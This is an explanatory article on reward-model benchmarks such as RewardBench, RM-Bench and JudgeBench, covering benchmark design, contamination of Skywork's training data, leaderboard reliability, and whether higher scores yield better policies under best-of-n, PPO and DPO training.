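Some of the factual errors occurred naturally, while others came from models told to make subtle mistakes. Reward models were worse at detecting the natural errors. This supports Frick and colleagues' objection, and a little over half of the Factuality items still use induced errors. The Safety section also no longer penalizes reward models for overvaluing refusals, which the first version usefully did. Each item now compares one answer that declines with three that comply.

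Random guessing is right 25% of the time with four answers to choose from, compared with 50% for pairs. Choosing among four is also harder for a reward model, because it must score the right answer above each of the other three. A model that orders 90% of pairs correctly would do this $0.9^3 = 73\%$ of the time if its errors were independent. The errors probably cluster, because all three comparisons involve the same right answer, so the true figure would lie between 73% and 90%.

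The Ties section has a different scoring rule. One prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers. A reward model earns credit for scoring every correct answer above every incorrect one. It earns further credit if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose it gives "red" 5.0, "violet" 3.0, the other five colors scores in between, and "pink", the highest-scoring incorrect answer, 2.5. It meets the first condition but fails the second, because the gap between "violet" and "pink" is 0.5 and the spread from "red" to "violet" is 2.0. A policy trained on these rewards would have a stronger incentive to say "red" every time than to avoid wrong answers. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the result, so the rule works for reward models with different scales.

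The total is the unweighted average of the six section scores. Since the Ties section has 102 prompts and the Focus section has 495, each Ties prompt affects the total almost five times as much as each Focus prompt.

Malik and colleagues report that reward models score about 20 points lower on average on the benchmark's second version than on its first. In Liu and colleagues' results for 24 older reward models, the average drop is slightly larger, at 24 points, and individual drops range from 17 to 43. ArmoRM, for example, drops from 90.4 to 66.5. Part of the decline comes from the four-answer format, and the rest from harder material. Most reward models in the published ranking get fewer than half of the precise-instruction items right.

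### Other benchmarks

Four more benchmarks appeared in 2024, and researchers often report them alongside the two versions of RewardBench.

| Benchmark | What it tests | How its makers decided which answer is better |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Noticing small errors despite differences in style | They introduced slight changes, such as one wrong word |
| RMB | Helpfulness and harmlessness across 49 kinds of task | GPT-4 rated each answer, and people checked the data |
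| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human votes | Agreement with chatbot users | Users voted on 16,038 pairs of answers |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, correctness | Finding correct answers among 32 from one model | Programs checked answers to 2,555 prompts |
| JudgeBench | Difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding | The questions have answers that can be verified |

RM-Bench has three levels of difficulty, and at the hardest level the wrong answer has the more attractive style. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, which scores 94.3 on RewardBench, gets 72% right when the styles match but only 42% at the hardest level.

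Frick and colleagues designed Preference Proxy Evaluations to resemble the conditions of RLHF. The votes come from 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. For the correctness part, the researchers drew 32 answers to each prompt from a single language model, much as best-of-n sampling does. They left out most prompts for which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct. The wrong answers are mistakes the model made without being asked to, and they can be hard to spot. On a set of programming problems where guessing would score 50%, ArmoRM scored 54% and InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 44%.

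### Disagreement between benchmarks

Liu and colleagues found that reward models that do well on one of these benchmarks often don't do well on the others, which suggests that the benchmarks don't all measure one general quality. As RewardBench scores rise from about 80 to above 90, scores elsewhere may go up, go down or stay the same. For example, ArmoRM, which extends FsfairX to score separate aspects of an answer, scored 5.7 points higher than FsfairX on RewardBench, but 2.5 points lower on the Chatbot Arena votes and 5.6 points lower on RMB.

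Correlation measures the pattern over many models. A value of 1 means that scores on two benchmarks rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. According to the blog post *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Liu and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.03 between RewardBench 2 and the Chatbot Arena votes. Their published scores for the 24 older reward models give nearly the same value, along with these others:

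| Benchmarks compared | Correlation over 24 reward models |
|---|---|
| RewardBench and RewardBench 2 | 0.87 |
| RMB and Chatbot Arena votes | 0.80 |
| RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench | 0.39 |
| RewardBench 2 and RMB | 0.16 |
| RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena votes | 0.04 |
| RewardBench and Chatbot Arena votes | −0.03 |

The two versions of RewardBench agree closely with each other, and so do the two tests of general preference, one judged by GPT-4 and the other by a crowd of users. The RewardBench versions agree poorly with the preference tests. A likely reason is that RewardBench mostly contains answers with a definite fault, while chatbot users often choose between two acceptable answers.

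With only 24 models, one unusual model can change these numbers a lot. QRM-Gemma-2-27B ties for the highest RewardBench 2 score in this group, 76.7, but agrees with just 52% of the Arena votes, barely above chance. Leaving it out raises the correlation between those two tests from 0.04 to 0.31, which is still weak.

Malik and colleagues reached an apparently opposite result. Across 17 reward models they trained, correlations among five tests ranged from 0.89 to 0.98, with 0.89 between RewardBench 2 and the Arena votes. But the 17 included three deliberately bad models, trained as controls, with RewardBench 2 scores between 6 and 42. On every benchmark, at least two of these scored far below the rest, which raises all the correlations. Without the three controls, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and the Arena votes in their data is 0.46. The benchmarks are therefore much more consistent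 in identifying broken reward models than in ranking the working ones, which is usually what people choosing a reward model need.

### The current leaders

Malik and colleagues' ranking covers both scalar reward models, which return a number, and language models prompted to act as judges. These are the top ten in the April 2026 version of their paper, with two of the six section scores:

| Model | Type | RewardBench 2 | Math | Focus |
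|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 77.6 | 98.4 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Judge | 82.1 | 72.7 | 96.8 |
| LMUnit-Llama3.1-70B | Judge | 80.5 | 71.6 | 97.0 |
| PGRM, from Databricks | Scalar | 80.0 | 74.0 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 79.5 | 89.8 | 80.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 78.4 | 77.0 | 96.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judge | 77.7 | 85.2 | 84.1 |
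| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 76.7 | 70.0 | 95.4 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 76.5 | 69.9 | 90.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 76.5 | 74.9 | 86.2 |

The leader has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the LMUnit models ranked below it, which grade an answer against a list of specific criteria. Language models used as judges have still narrowed the gap considerably. In the 2024 RewardBench paper, the best open model used this way scored 75.4, almost 14 points behind ArmoRM. The gap at the top of RewardBench 2 is two points. The two Gemini models, both general-purpose chat models, lead in mathematics but trail on Focus, which tests whether a model notices that an answer has drifted from the question.

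A judge's score also depends on how researchers ask it to judge. Malik and colleagues tried having each judge pick the best of four answers and having it rate each answer from 1 to 10, then reported whichever method worked better for that model. Judges often gave several answers the same rating, which earned partial credit. On Frick and colleagues' correctness test, Claude 3.5 averaged 68% with one set of judging instructions and 59% with another. That difference would move it from second place in their table to below ArmoRM.

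On JudgeBench, judges that reason at length before answering do even better. Liu and colleagues list OpenAI's o3-mini at 86.2% on its highest reasoning setting and their leading 8-billion-parameter model at 80.0%. An experimental version of that model, trained on additional data, scores 83.4% on JudgeBench and 86.5% on RewardBench 2.

More recent results are harder to verify. In June 2026, Wizwand's *reward modeling*, a web page that tracks published scores, listed top scores of 92.1 on RewardBench 2 and 93.3 on JudgeBench, where the leading system was OpenRS. On the same page, the experimental Skywork model still ranked first on RewardBench, RM-Bench, RMB and the Arena votes. Malik and colleagues' ranking is older but more dependable, because one group tested all the models. However, the general-purpose judges in its top ten date from 2025, and their successors could well change the order.

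## How far can the published rankings be trusted?

Most of the test pairs behind these rankings are public, so they can get into a reward model's training data by accident, which is known as contamination. Developers can also choose training data that happens to suit a test. Either can raise a reward model's score without making it better at judging new answers. The best-documented case involves Skywork, an AI group at the company Kunlun, whose reward models ranked first and seventh on RewardBench in October 2024.

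### The Skywork overlap

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) describes models trained on about 82,000 public preference pairs. A third came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset of questions and answers written by Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest open model. The Magpie method gives a chat model the start of a conversation without the user's message, so the model writes a question and then answers it. ArmoRM's scores determined which answers were chosen and which were rejected.

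Questions invented this way should rarely match an existing test, but many did. Nathan Lambert reported the overlap on the code-sharing site GitHub as natolambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. His script lists every run of 7 to 13 consecutive words in the test prompts and the training prompts, then counts the runs they share. One shared run of seven words is enough for a match. A shared passage of $k$ words, where $k$ is at least 13, contains $k-6$ runs of seven words, $k-7$ runs of eight, and so on, so its score is

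$$(k-6) + (k-7) + \dots + (k-12) = 7k - 63$$

Lambert's three examples score 2,128, 350 and 294. If each score comes from a single passage without repetition, the matching passages are 313, 59 and 51 words long, not counting one-letter words, which the script ignores. Matches that long are surely copies, though a match of only seven words may be a stock phrase.

The script found that 5,402 training prompts, or 6.6% of the set, overlapped the test, and that 673 test prompts had a match. Lambert's counts by subset add up as follows:

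| RewardBench section | Test prompts | With a match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 37 | 10% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 41 | 9% |
| Safety | 740 | 65 | 9% |
| Reasoning, mathematics | 447 | 233 | 52% |
| Reasoning, coding | 984 | 297 | 30% |

The coding matches are spread almost evenly over six programming languages, with 44 to 53 in each, so they probably represent about fifty distinct problems. The script also searches each source dataset separately and counts a test prompt twice if it matches in two of them, so fewer than 673 test prompts may be affected.

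Lambert called the overlap unintentional. He thought Meta had probably trained Llama 3.1 405B on some of these prompts, which the model then reproduced when asked to invent questions, but he said their origin needed more investigation. Meta could have done this without using RewardBench itself, because some of the benchmark's prompts came from popular training sets such as Alpaca. More recent evidence makes this explanation more plausible. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found that some public base models can reproduce whole test questions and reference answers that are absent from their input. They tested language models on 20 benchmarks, and giving no credit for leaked items changed the models' ranking.

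Lambert published the overlapping prompts and a cleaned copy of the dataset. He also flagged leaderboard models known to have trained on the original.

### Scores after cleaning

Skywork removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs and retrained both models on the remaining 77,000 or so. The totals went up:

| Reward model | Training data | Total | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
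| 8 billion parameters | Original | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| 8 billion parameters | Cleaned | 93.1 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
| 27 billion parameters | Original | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| 27 billion parameters | Cleaned | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |

Reasoning had by far the most matches, so if the overlap had inflated the scores, removing the matching pairs should have lowered the Reasoning score most. Instead, that score rose for both models. Skywork's first place did not depend on the removed pairs, because the best competing score at the time was 92.7.

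In the cleaned set, the number of overlapping training prompts fell from 5,402 to 445, but 460 test prompts still had a match. The remaining matches came from other sources, so Llama 3.1 405B cannot account for the whole overlap. Liu and colleagues also retrained without any of the matching pairs and report virtually identical results, which is better evidence that the overlap was not raising the scores.

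A likely reason is that the script compares only prompts. A reward model trained on a test question may still have to judge two answers that were not in its training data. Contamination that includes the answers can have a much larger effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) added three copies of six complete benchmarks to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter language model. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for a model trained on clean data.

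The reason Skywork's scores rose is less clear. Liu and colleagues suggest that the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's. Their later tests of individual datasets fit this idea. A reward model trained on Magpie Ultra alone scored 68.1 on RewardBench, while one trained on a similar dataset made with Llama 3.1 70B scored 87.7. But the retraining also used a validation set to decide when to stop, and Skywork reports only one model of each size. Over seven benchmarks, the smaller model's average fell from 70.1 to 69.1 after cleaning, while the larger model's rose from 70.5 to 71.2. The gains of about half a point on RewardBench could easily be ordinary variation between training runs.

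Skywork's data was not unusual in overlapping with the test. Its researchers ran Lambert's script on two other widely used preference datasets:

| Dataset | Overlapping training prompts | Test prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork, original | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork, cleaned | 445 | 460 |

FsfairX and ArmoRM were both built with Preference 700K. That dataset and Nectar are older than Llama 3.1, so their overlap with RewardBench must have another cause. Their makers may have drawn on the same public prompt collections as RewardBench. More overlap did not bring higher scores. When Skywork trained its two base models on Preference 700K, they scored 86.9 and 88.1, more than five points below the versions trained on Skywork's own data.

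### A test of Skywork's second generation

In July 2025 Skywork released a second series of reward models, including an experimental "40M" version that scored higher than any earlier reward model on seven benchmarks. Zhilin Wang soon questioned these results in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. Skywork had not released the new training data and had no plans to do so. Its model also led on benchmarks whose scores barely correlate with one another. Wang was most surprised by JudgeBench, where a model that produces a score in one step was competitive with systems that reason at length.

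He also suspected the base model, because reward models built on Llama 3.1 did much better than those built on the newer Qwen3. He gives gaps of 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench for models trained on the same data, but those figures match the 40M version, which had extra data. Liu and colleagues' results show gaps of 10.2 and 6.6 points between models with equal training data.

Without the data, Wang looked for indirect evidence in JudgeBench's 154 knowledge questions. Their prompts end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen answer five times, for example "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers. Each answer still stated its choice elsewhere, so he expected a reward model that had not been fitted to the format to score the same as before.

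| Skywork reward model, 8 billion parameters | Original accuracy | After the edit | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1, 40M version | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| First series, Llama 3.1, original data | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |
| First series, Llama 3.1, cleaned data | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

Contamination probably did not cause the drops of about five points. Skywork released the original data for its first series in September 2024, a month before JudgeBench appeared, and the model trained on that data also lost 5.5 points. The repeated letters may make an answer's choice easier to find. Only the further eight or nine points lost by the 40M version are therefore suspicious.

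With so few questions, even this difference is uncertain. The 40M version had a net loss of 21 correct verdicts, and its closest sibling had a net loss of seven. Wang doesn't report how many verdicts changed in each direction. Treating the two models' results as independent, the gap of 14 is nearly three standard errors if every change was from right to wrong, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The gap is less than two standard errors if each model also corrected ten earlier mistakes, with the net losses unchanged.

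Wang calls the design imperfect and says that the 40M version was possibly, but not definitively, gaming the benchmark. He also notes that fitting the format is different from having seen the underlying questions. The model could have learned the format from other data that uses the same instruction. Wang also has a possible competing interest that his post does not mention. He is the first author of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset published by NVIDIA, whose reward models compete with Skywork's. But anyone can repeat his test, because the models and questions are public.

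Skywork doesn't appear to have answered Wang directly, but a passage in the revised version of Liu and colleagues' report on the second series comes closest. The researchers had removed every training pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. They later searched for shared runs of as few as five words, this time including the answers, and had a large language model review the matches. The review found no true contamination. This search was much stricter, but it doesn't settle Wang's question. The instruction about repeated letters is longer than five words, so the search should flag any training pair that contains it, but the reviewing model could then classify it as a common phrase. Outsiders also can't repeat the search without the data.

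Wang's result is a good reason to discount the 40M version's JudgeBench score. It is little evidence against the standard Llama version, which leads the RewardBench 2 ranking and lost no more than the older models did. That version remains an important baseline. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 86.2 over three benchmarks for its best system and 85.6 for Skywork's model, a margin so small that slight inflation of either score could change which one leads.

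### Fitting a benchmark without copying it

Developers can overfit to a benchmark without training on any of its items, by repeatedly choosing the data and methods that score best on it. Skywork's 2024 report compares eight loss functions by their RewardBench totals, and the best one led by 0.1 points. Unreleased versions of the group's two models, made with further data selection, scored 96.8 and 95.5. The group wrote that it could not tell whether those scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal.

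Reward models can also pick up shortcuts. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes one in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where the chosen answer often puts the final result in a box and the rejected answer puts it after a heading. A reward model trained on preference data made with GPT-4 can learn to prefer the boxed answer without having seen the test.

RewardBench 2 reports that scores on the benchmark's two versions were less closely related for other developers' models than for the reward models Malik and colleagues trained themselves. They took this as a hint that developers had overfitted their models to the first version. The evidence is weak, because their own models shared a training setup and included some tuned for downstream performance, so one would expect more consistent results from them anyway. Skywork's cleaned models show the same pattern on a small scale. They gained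 about half a point on the first version, but they score 1.3 and 0.5 points lower than the original models on the second.

Because developers build on one another's work, one model fitted to a benchmark can affect many others in the ranking. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench were built directly or indirectly on the same base model or had highly similar training data.

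### The incentive to withhold data

Lambert could find the overlap in Skywork's first dataset because Skywork had published the data, but Wang could only run an indirect test on the second series. He argues that leaderboards therefore favor developers who withhold their data, because a developer who releases everything risks being flagged for contamination, while one who releases only the weights can earn the same rank with little chance that contamination will be discovered.

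Wang compares this to George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer an average price, which is too low for the owners of good cars, so those owners stop selling. In his version, developers who train carefully and publish their data lose to competitors who may have gamed the tests, and eventually give up. He accepts that companies can have legitimate business reasons for keeping data private.

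The first part of the argument is convincing, because open data lets other researchers check and reproduce results. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on Skywork's cleaned dataset and scored 66.9 on RM-Bench, close to the 67.6 of Skywork's own 27-billion-parameter model. Nobody outside Skywork can do this with the second series' data. The prediction that open developers will leave is more speculative, and Wang offers no evidence that any have.

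Publishing training data doesn't remove the temptation to leave test material in it either. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of open English and French language models, says its team was unsure whether removing test material was in its own interest. The team expected comparisons with models whose makers had not disclosed or thoroughly cleaned their data. It then modeled contamination as a game between developers, in which better detection would reduce the incentive to contaminate.

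### Possible remedies

Wang's most immediate proposal is to label every model on a leaderboard as open-source, open-weight or closed. This would take almost no effort and would correct a flaw in RewardBench's contamination flag, which developers can avoid by keeping their data secret. Readers would then know which scores others can check, though not which ones are inflated.

Hidden test data would make direct copying much harder. Wang points to the SEAL leaderboard from the data company Scale AI as an example to follow. But outsiders could not check the hidden pairs for mistakes, and critics found several of RewardBench's weaknesses by examining its public data. The organizers would also have to run every model themselves, and testing a commercial model would still mean sending the questions to its owner.

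A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, lists other protections. Benchmark makers can withhold the correct labels, encrypt the test files, or insert a distinctive string that helps other developers filter the test out of their training data. The string works only if developers check for it, and it would probably not have stopped the suspected Magpie leak, because a model can reproduce a question without the string.

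Writing new questions for a benchmark keeps them out of training data only for a while. Most of RewardBench 2's prompts were previously unpublished, so those could not have been in older public datasets, but developers can train on them once they are public. The survey describes benchmarks that keep adding programming problems published after a model's training data ends. Researchers can also choose existing benchmarks by date. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses ones released no more than a month before its base model. This makes it less likely that the base model was trained on the test questions, but later preference data could still contain them.

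The most direct check is to train the same starting policy with each reward model and test the results. Fitting a reward model to a list of answer pairs would do little to improve its score on this test, because the policy produces new answers throughout training. However, training a policy for every reward model takes a lot of compute. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-n sampling, in which every model ranked the same 16 answers to each prompt, but only 17 with PPO. For the PPO tests, they had to exclude reward models that split text into tokens differently from the policy, which would rule out many models on a public leaderboard.

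The revised Skywork report includes such training runs and a comparison against human judgements. Policies trained with the standard Llama version of the second series scored higher on four chat benchmarks than those trained with Skywork's earlier reward models. Skywork reports no such runs for the 40M version.

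## Does a higher leaderboard score lead to a better trained model?

A high leaderboard score is good evidence that a reward model will choose well in best-of-n sampling. For training, the score is mainly useful for ruling out reward models with very low scores, which produce bad policies. Among reasonably accurate reward models, a higher score often doesn't lead to a better policy and sometimes leads to a worse one.

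### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model much as a leaderboard tests it. In both cases the model scores existing answers, and only the order of the scores matters. A reward model that ranked every set of answers correctly would always pick the best one, however small the gaps between its scores.

Malik and colleagues tested how well a reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts its ability to pick good answers. Tülu 3 8B SFT, a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned on example answers but not yet on preferences, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average benchmark score of its picks was 0.87. The Factuality section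 of RewardBench 2 was the best single predictor, and the Math section predicted results in both mathematics and coding well.

That figure holds for a policy that often makes mistakes. When the researchers tried stronger chat models, so many of the 16 answers were correct that the choice of reward model mattered less. The 113 reward models also ranged from very good to very bad, which raises any correlation. The paper lists individual results for 17 reward models, including the three deliberately bad controls. Among the other 14, the correlation is 0.65.

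Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, reached a similar result in a different way. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model and reversed a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model took a turn as the gold model while the other nine acted as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, the researchers measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench's pairs, with the gold model deciding which answer was better. They then optimized the policy against the proxy and calculated how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

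$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}} - J_{\text{start}}}{J_{\text{gold}} - J_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $J$ is the average gold reward of the starting policy, of the policy optimized against the proxy, or of one optimized directly against the gold model with the same settings. If these averages are 1.0, 2.5 and 3.0, optimizing against the proxy achieved 75% of the gain from optimizing against the gold model. The correlation between accuracy and this fraction was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for PPO.

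### PPO with better and worse reward models

Malik and colleagues also ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each run from Tülu 3 8B SFT and using the same prompts. They took the best checkpoint from each run and averaged its scores on nine tasks. The starting policy averaged 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-n result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu 3, with Tülu preference data in training | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
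| The same, but deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tülu 3, with only Skywork's data | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

(The best-of-n and PPO averages cover different tasks, so they are not comparable with each other.)

The nine reward models in the first row differ by almost 19 points on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them differ by only 1.2 points. The best policy overall came from a reward model that scored 55.5, the second-lowest score in that row. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is 0.72 over all 17 reward models, but −0.72 when the three bad controls are excluded.

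The negative figure comes mostly from the Llama-based reward models. They had the highest leaderboard scores and the best results in best-of-n sampling, yet PPO training with them barely improved the policy. Training with the highest-scoring one improved the starting policy by 0.4 points, compared with 6.6 points for the reward model that worked best in PPO. Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage, meaning that the policy and the reward model came from different starting models.

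The mismatch was relatively small, because Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both trained from the same Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in their later training. Reward models from unrelated families might do worse still, but the researchers did not test any with PPO. A reward model doesn't have to start from exactly the same checkpoint as the policy, though, since two of the nine successful ones were built on a later version of Tülu 3.

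It is unclear why the mismatch hurts. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank answers from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models do, but this doesn't explain why PPO should fail. The KL penalty may have contributed, since the best penalty strength differs between reward models. The researchers found the same gap when they repeated the Llama runs with a penalty coefficient of 0.0325 instead of 0.05, but these values cover only a narrow range.

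An earlier experiment found little benefit from better reward models even when the reward model and policy shared a lineage. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained four reward models from Tülu 2, the previous generation, and used each to train a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 policy. The reward models had 13 or 70 billion parameters. They trained two on UltraFeedback alone and two on a larger mix of six datasets that included it.

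| Reward model | RewardBench | Best of 16 | GSM8K after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The starting policy averaged 56.8 over all 11 benchmarks, and PPO training with each of the four reward models improved that average. But the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the lowest average of the four, and the one with the lowest RewardBench score produced the second highest. Best-of-n results did not reliably predict the average after PPO either, although the 70-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model was best by both measures. Most of its advantage after PPO came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the starting policy scored 46.0.

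The PPO averages are close together partly because Ivison and colleagues included tests of factual knowledge, which preference training hardly changed. Their best-of-n test included only tasks with long written answers. Scores on individual tests varied more. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges chat answers, the larger mix model produced a win rate of 31.6%, compared with 25.7 to 26.7% for the other three. Someone who wanted a better chatbot might reasonably have chosen it, even though its overall average was lower than that of the smallest UltraFeedback model.

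### Copying the recipe

Malik and colleagues advise developers who use PPO to train their own reward model with the data and settings of a top-ranked one, starting from a model in the same lineage as the policy, rather than use the top-ranked model's checkpoint.

They tested this advice directly. They trained two reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Skywork's and Tülu's preference data together, and a third from Tülu 3 8B SFT with the same data, learning rate and number of passes. The Llama versions scored 72.6 and 72.1 on RewardBench 2, and PPO with them produced policies that scored 54.5 and 55.8. The Tülu version, which copied the recipe, scored 68.0 on the leaderboard but produced a policy that scored 60.4.

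The advice weakens one of the main reasons for sharing reward models. For PPO, publishing the preference data may be more valuable than publishing the weights, and nobody outside Skywork can reproduce the full recipe of the RewardBench 2 leader without the company's private data. For best-of-n sampling, the downloaded weights are still a sensible choice, because the Llama-based models did best there.

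### Labeling preference pairs for DPO

Frick and colleagues used nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores to build training sets for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Llama generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. The answer with the highest reward became the chosen one, and the rejected one came from a randomly drawn rank that was the same for every reward model. The researchers then used DPO to train nine copies of Llama, one on each training set, and put them on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

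| Reward model used as labeller | Arena score of the trained chatbot |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM | 1189 |
| None (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, unchanged) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

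Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, with 340 billion parameters, therefore brought no detectable benefit. The best chatbot scored 38 points higher than the unchanged one, which means that users would prefer it about 55% of the time.

Among these top models, Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and Arena results. Skywork's larger model scored 93.8 on RewardBench, its smaller one 92.5 and ArmoRM about 90, but the chatbots trained with them ranked in the opposite order. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes was the best predictor of the final results, with a reported correlation of 0.77. This measure is one half of the researchers' own Preference Proxy Evaluations. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the results better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because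 training exploits any weak spot.

The figure of 0.77 is uncertain because it rests on nine models, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures on the same nine results, and the best of many usually looks better than it is. The test shows that votes by Chatbot Arena users predict later votes on the same site, but they might not predict performance in mathematics or coding. Frick and three of his co-authors had worked on Athene, which took the first two places, though blind voting protects that result from biased judging.

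### Why equal accuracy can give unequal results

Accuracy would be enough if gold scores were normally distributed and a proxy's only errors were independent and normally distributed too. In that case, as Wen and colleagues showed, the proxy's accuracy $a$ on random pairs fixes the share of an apparent improvement that is real. They solved the relation numerically, but it also has a simple form:

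$$\text{real share} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

At 75% accuracy the share is 50%, and at 90% accuracy it is 90%. Two reward models with equal accuracy would be equally useful.

Their best-of-n results did not all follow this curve. As optimization continued, hardly any proxies caused the gold reward to fall with one gold model, but nearly all did with another, even at similar accuracy. The proxies' errors must therefore have differed in kind, not only in number. Giving a very high reward to a terrible answer does more damage than misranking two mediocre ones, but both mistakes lower an accuracy score by the same amount.

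A second problem has nothing to do with errors. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can train a policy very slowly. What matters is the reward variance, a measure of how far apart the reward model places the answers that the policy actually gives:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar{r}(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

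where $\bar{r}(x)$ is the policy's average reward on the prompt. Suppose a policy gives four answers to a prompt, each 25% of the time, and two reward models both rank them correctly.

| Answer | Reward from the flat model | Reward from the spread-out model |
|---|---|---|
| A, the best | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| C | −0.01 | −0.3 |
| D, the worst | −0.03 | −0.9 |
| Variance | 0.0005 | 0.45 |

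Both models have an accuracy of 100%. The simplest kind of policy stores one adjustable number for each answer and turns these numbers into probabilities. One step of reinforcement learning with a step size of 1 changes each number by the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The average reward is zero here, so the number for answer A rises by $0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.225$ with the spread-out model and by $0.25 \times 0.03 = 0.0075$ with the flat one. The probability of A rises from 25% to 30.9% in the first case and to 25.2% in the second.

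A slow start might not matter if training soon sped up. The main theorem rules this out by showing that when the variance is low, the rate at which the steps can grow is low too. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\big)^{-1/3}$$

The variances in the example differ by a factor of 900, so this minimum is nearly ten times longer for the flat model. The theorem holds for any reward used to measure progress, including the true reward.

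Razin and colleagues then proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every comparison wrong. The inaccurate model only needs to give one good answer a much higher reward than all the others. Training then quickly makes that answer common, and the order of the rest hardly matters. The proof applies to the simple kind of policy in the example and assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from sampled answers.

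Multiplying all the rewards by 30 would make the flat model's four scores match the spread-out model's, but it would also multiply the noise in the estimated gradients. If the flat model gives gibberish a reward of −1, the rescaled reward is −30, and a single gibberish sample would outweigh all the differences among the four good answers. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling did not change their results.

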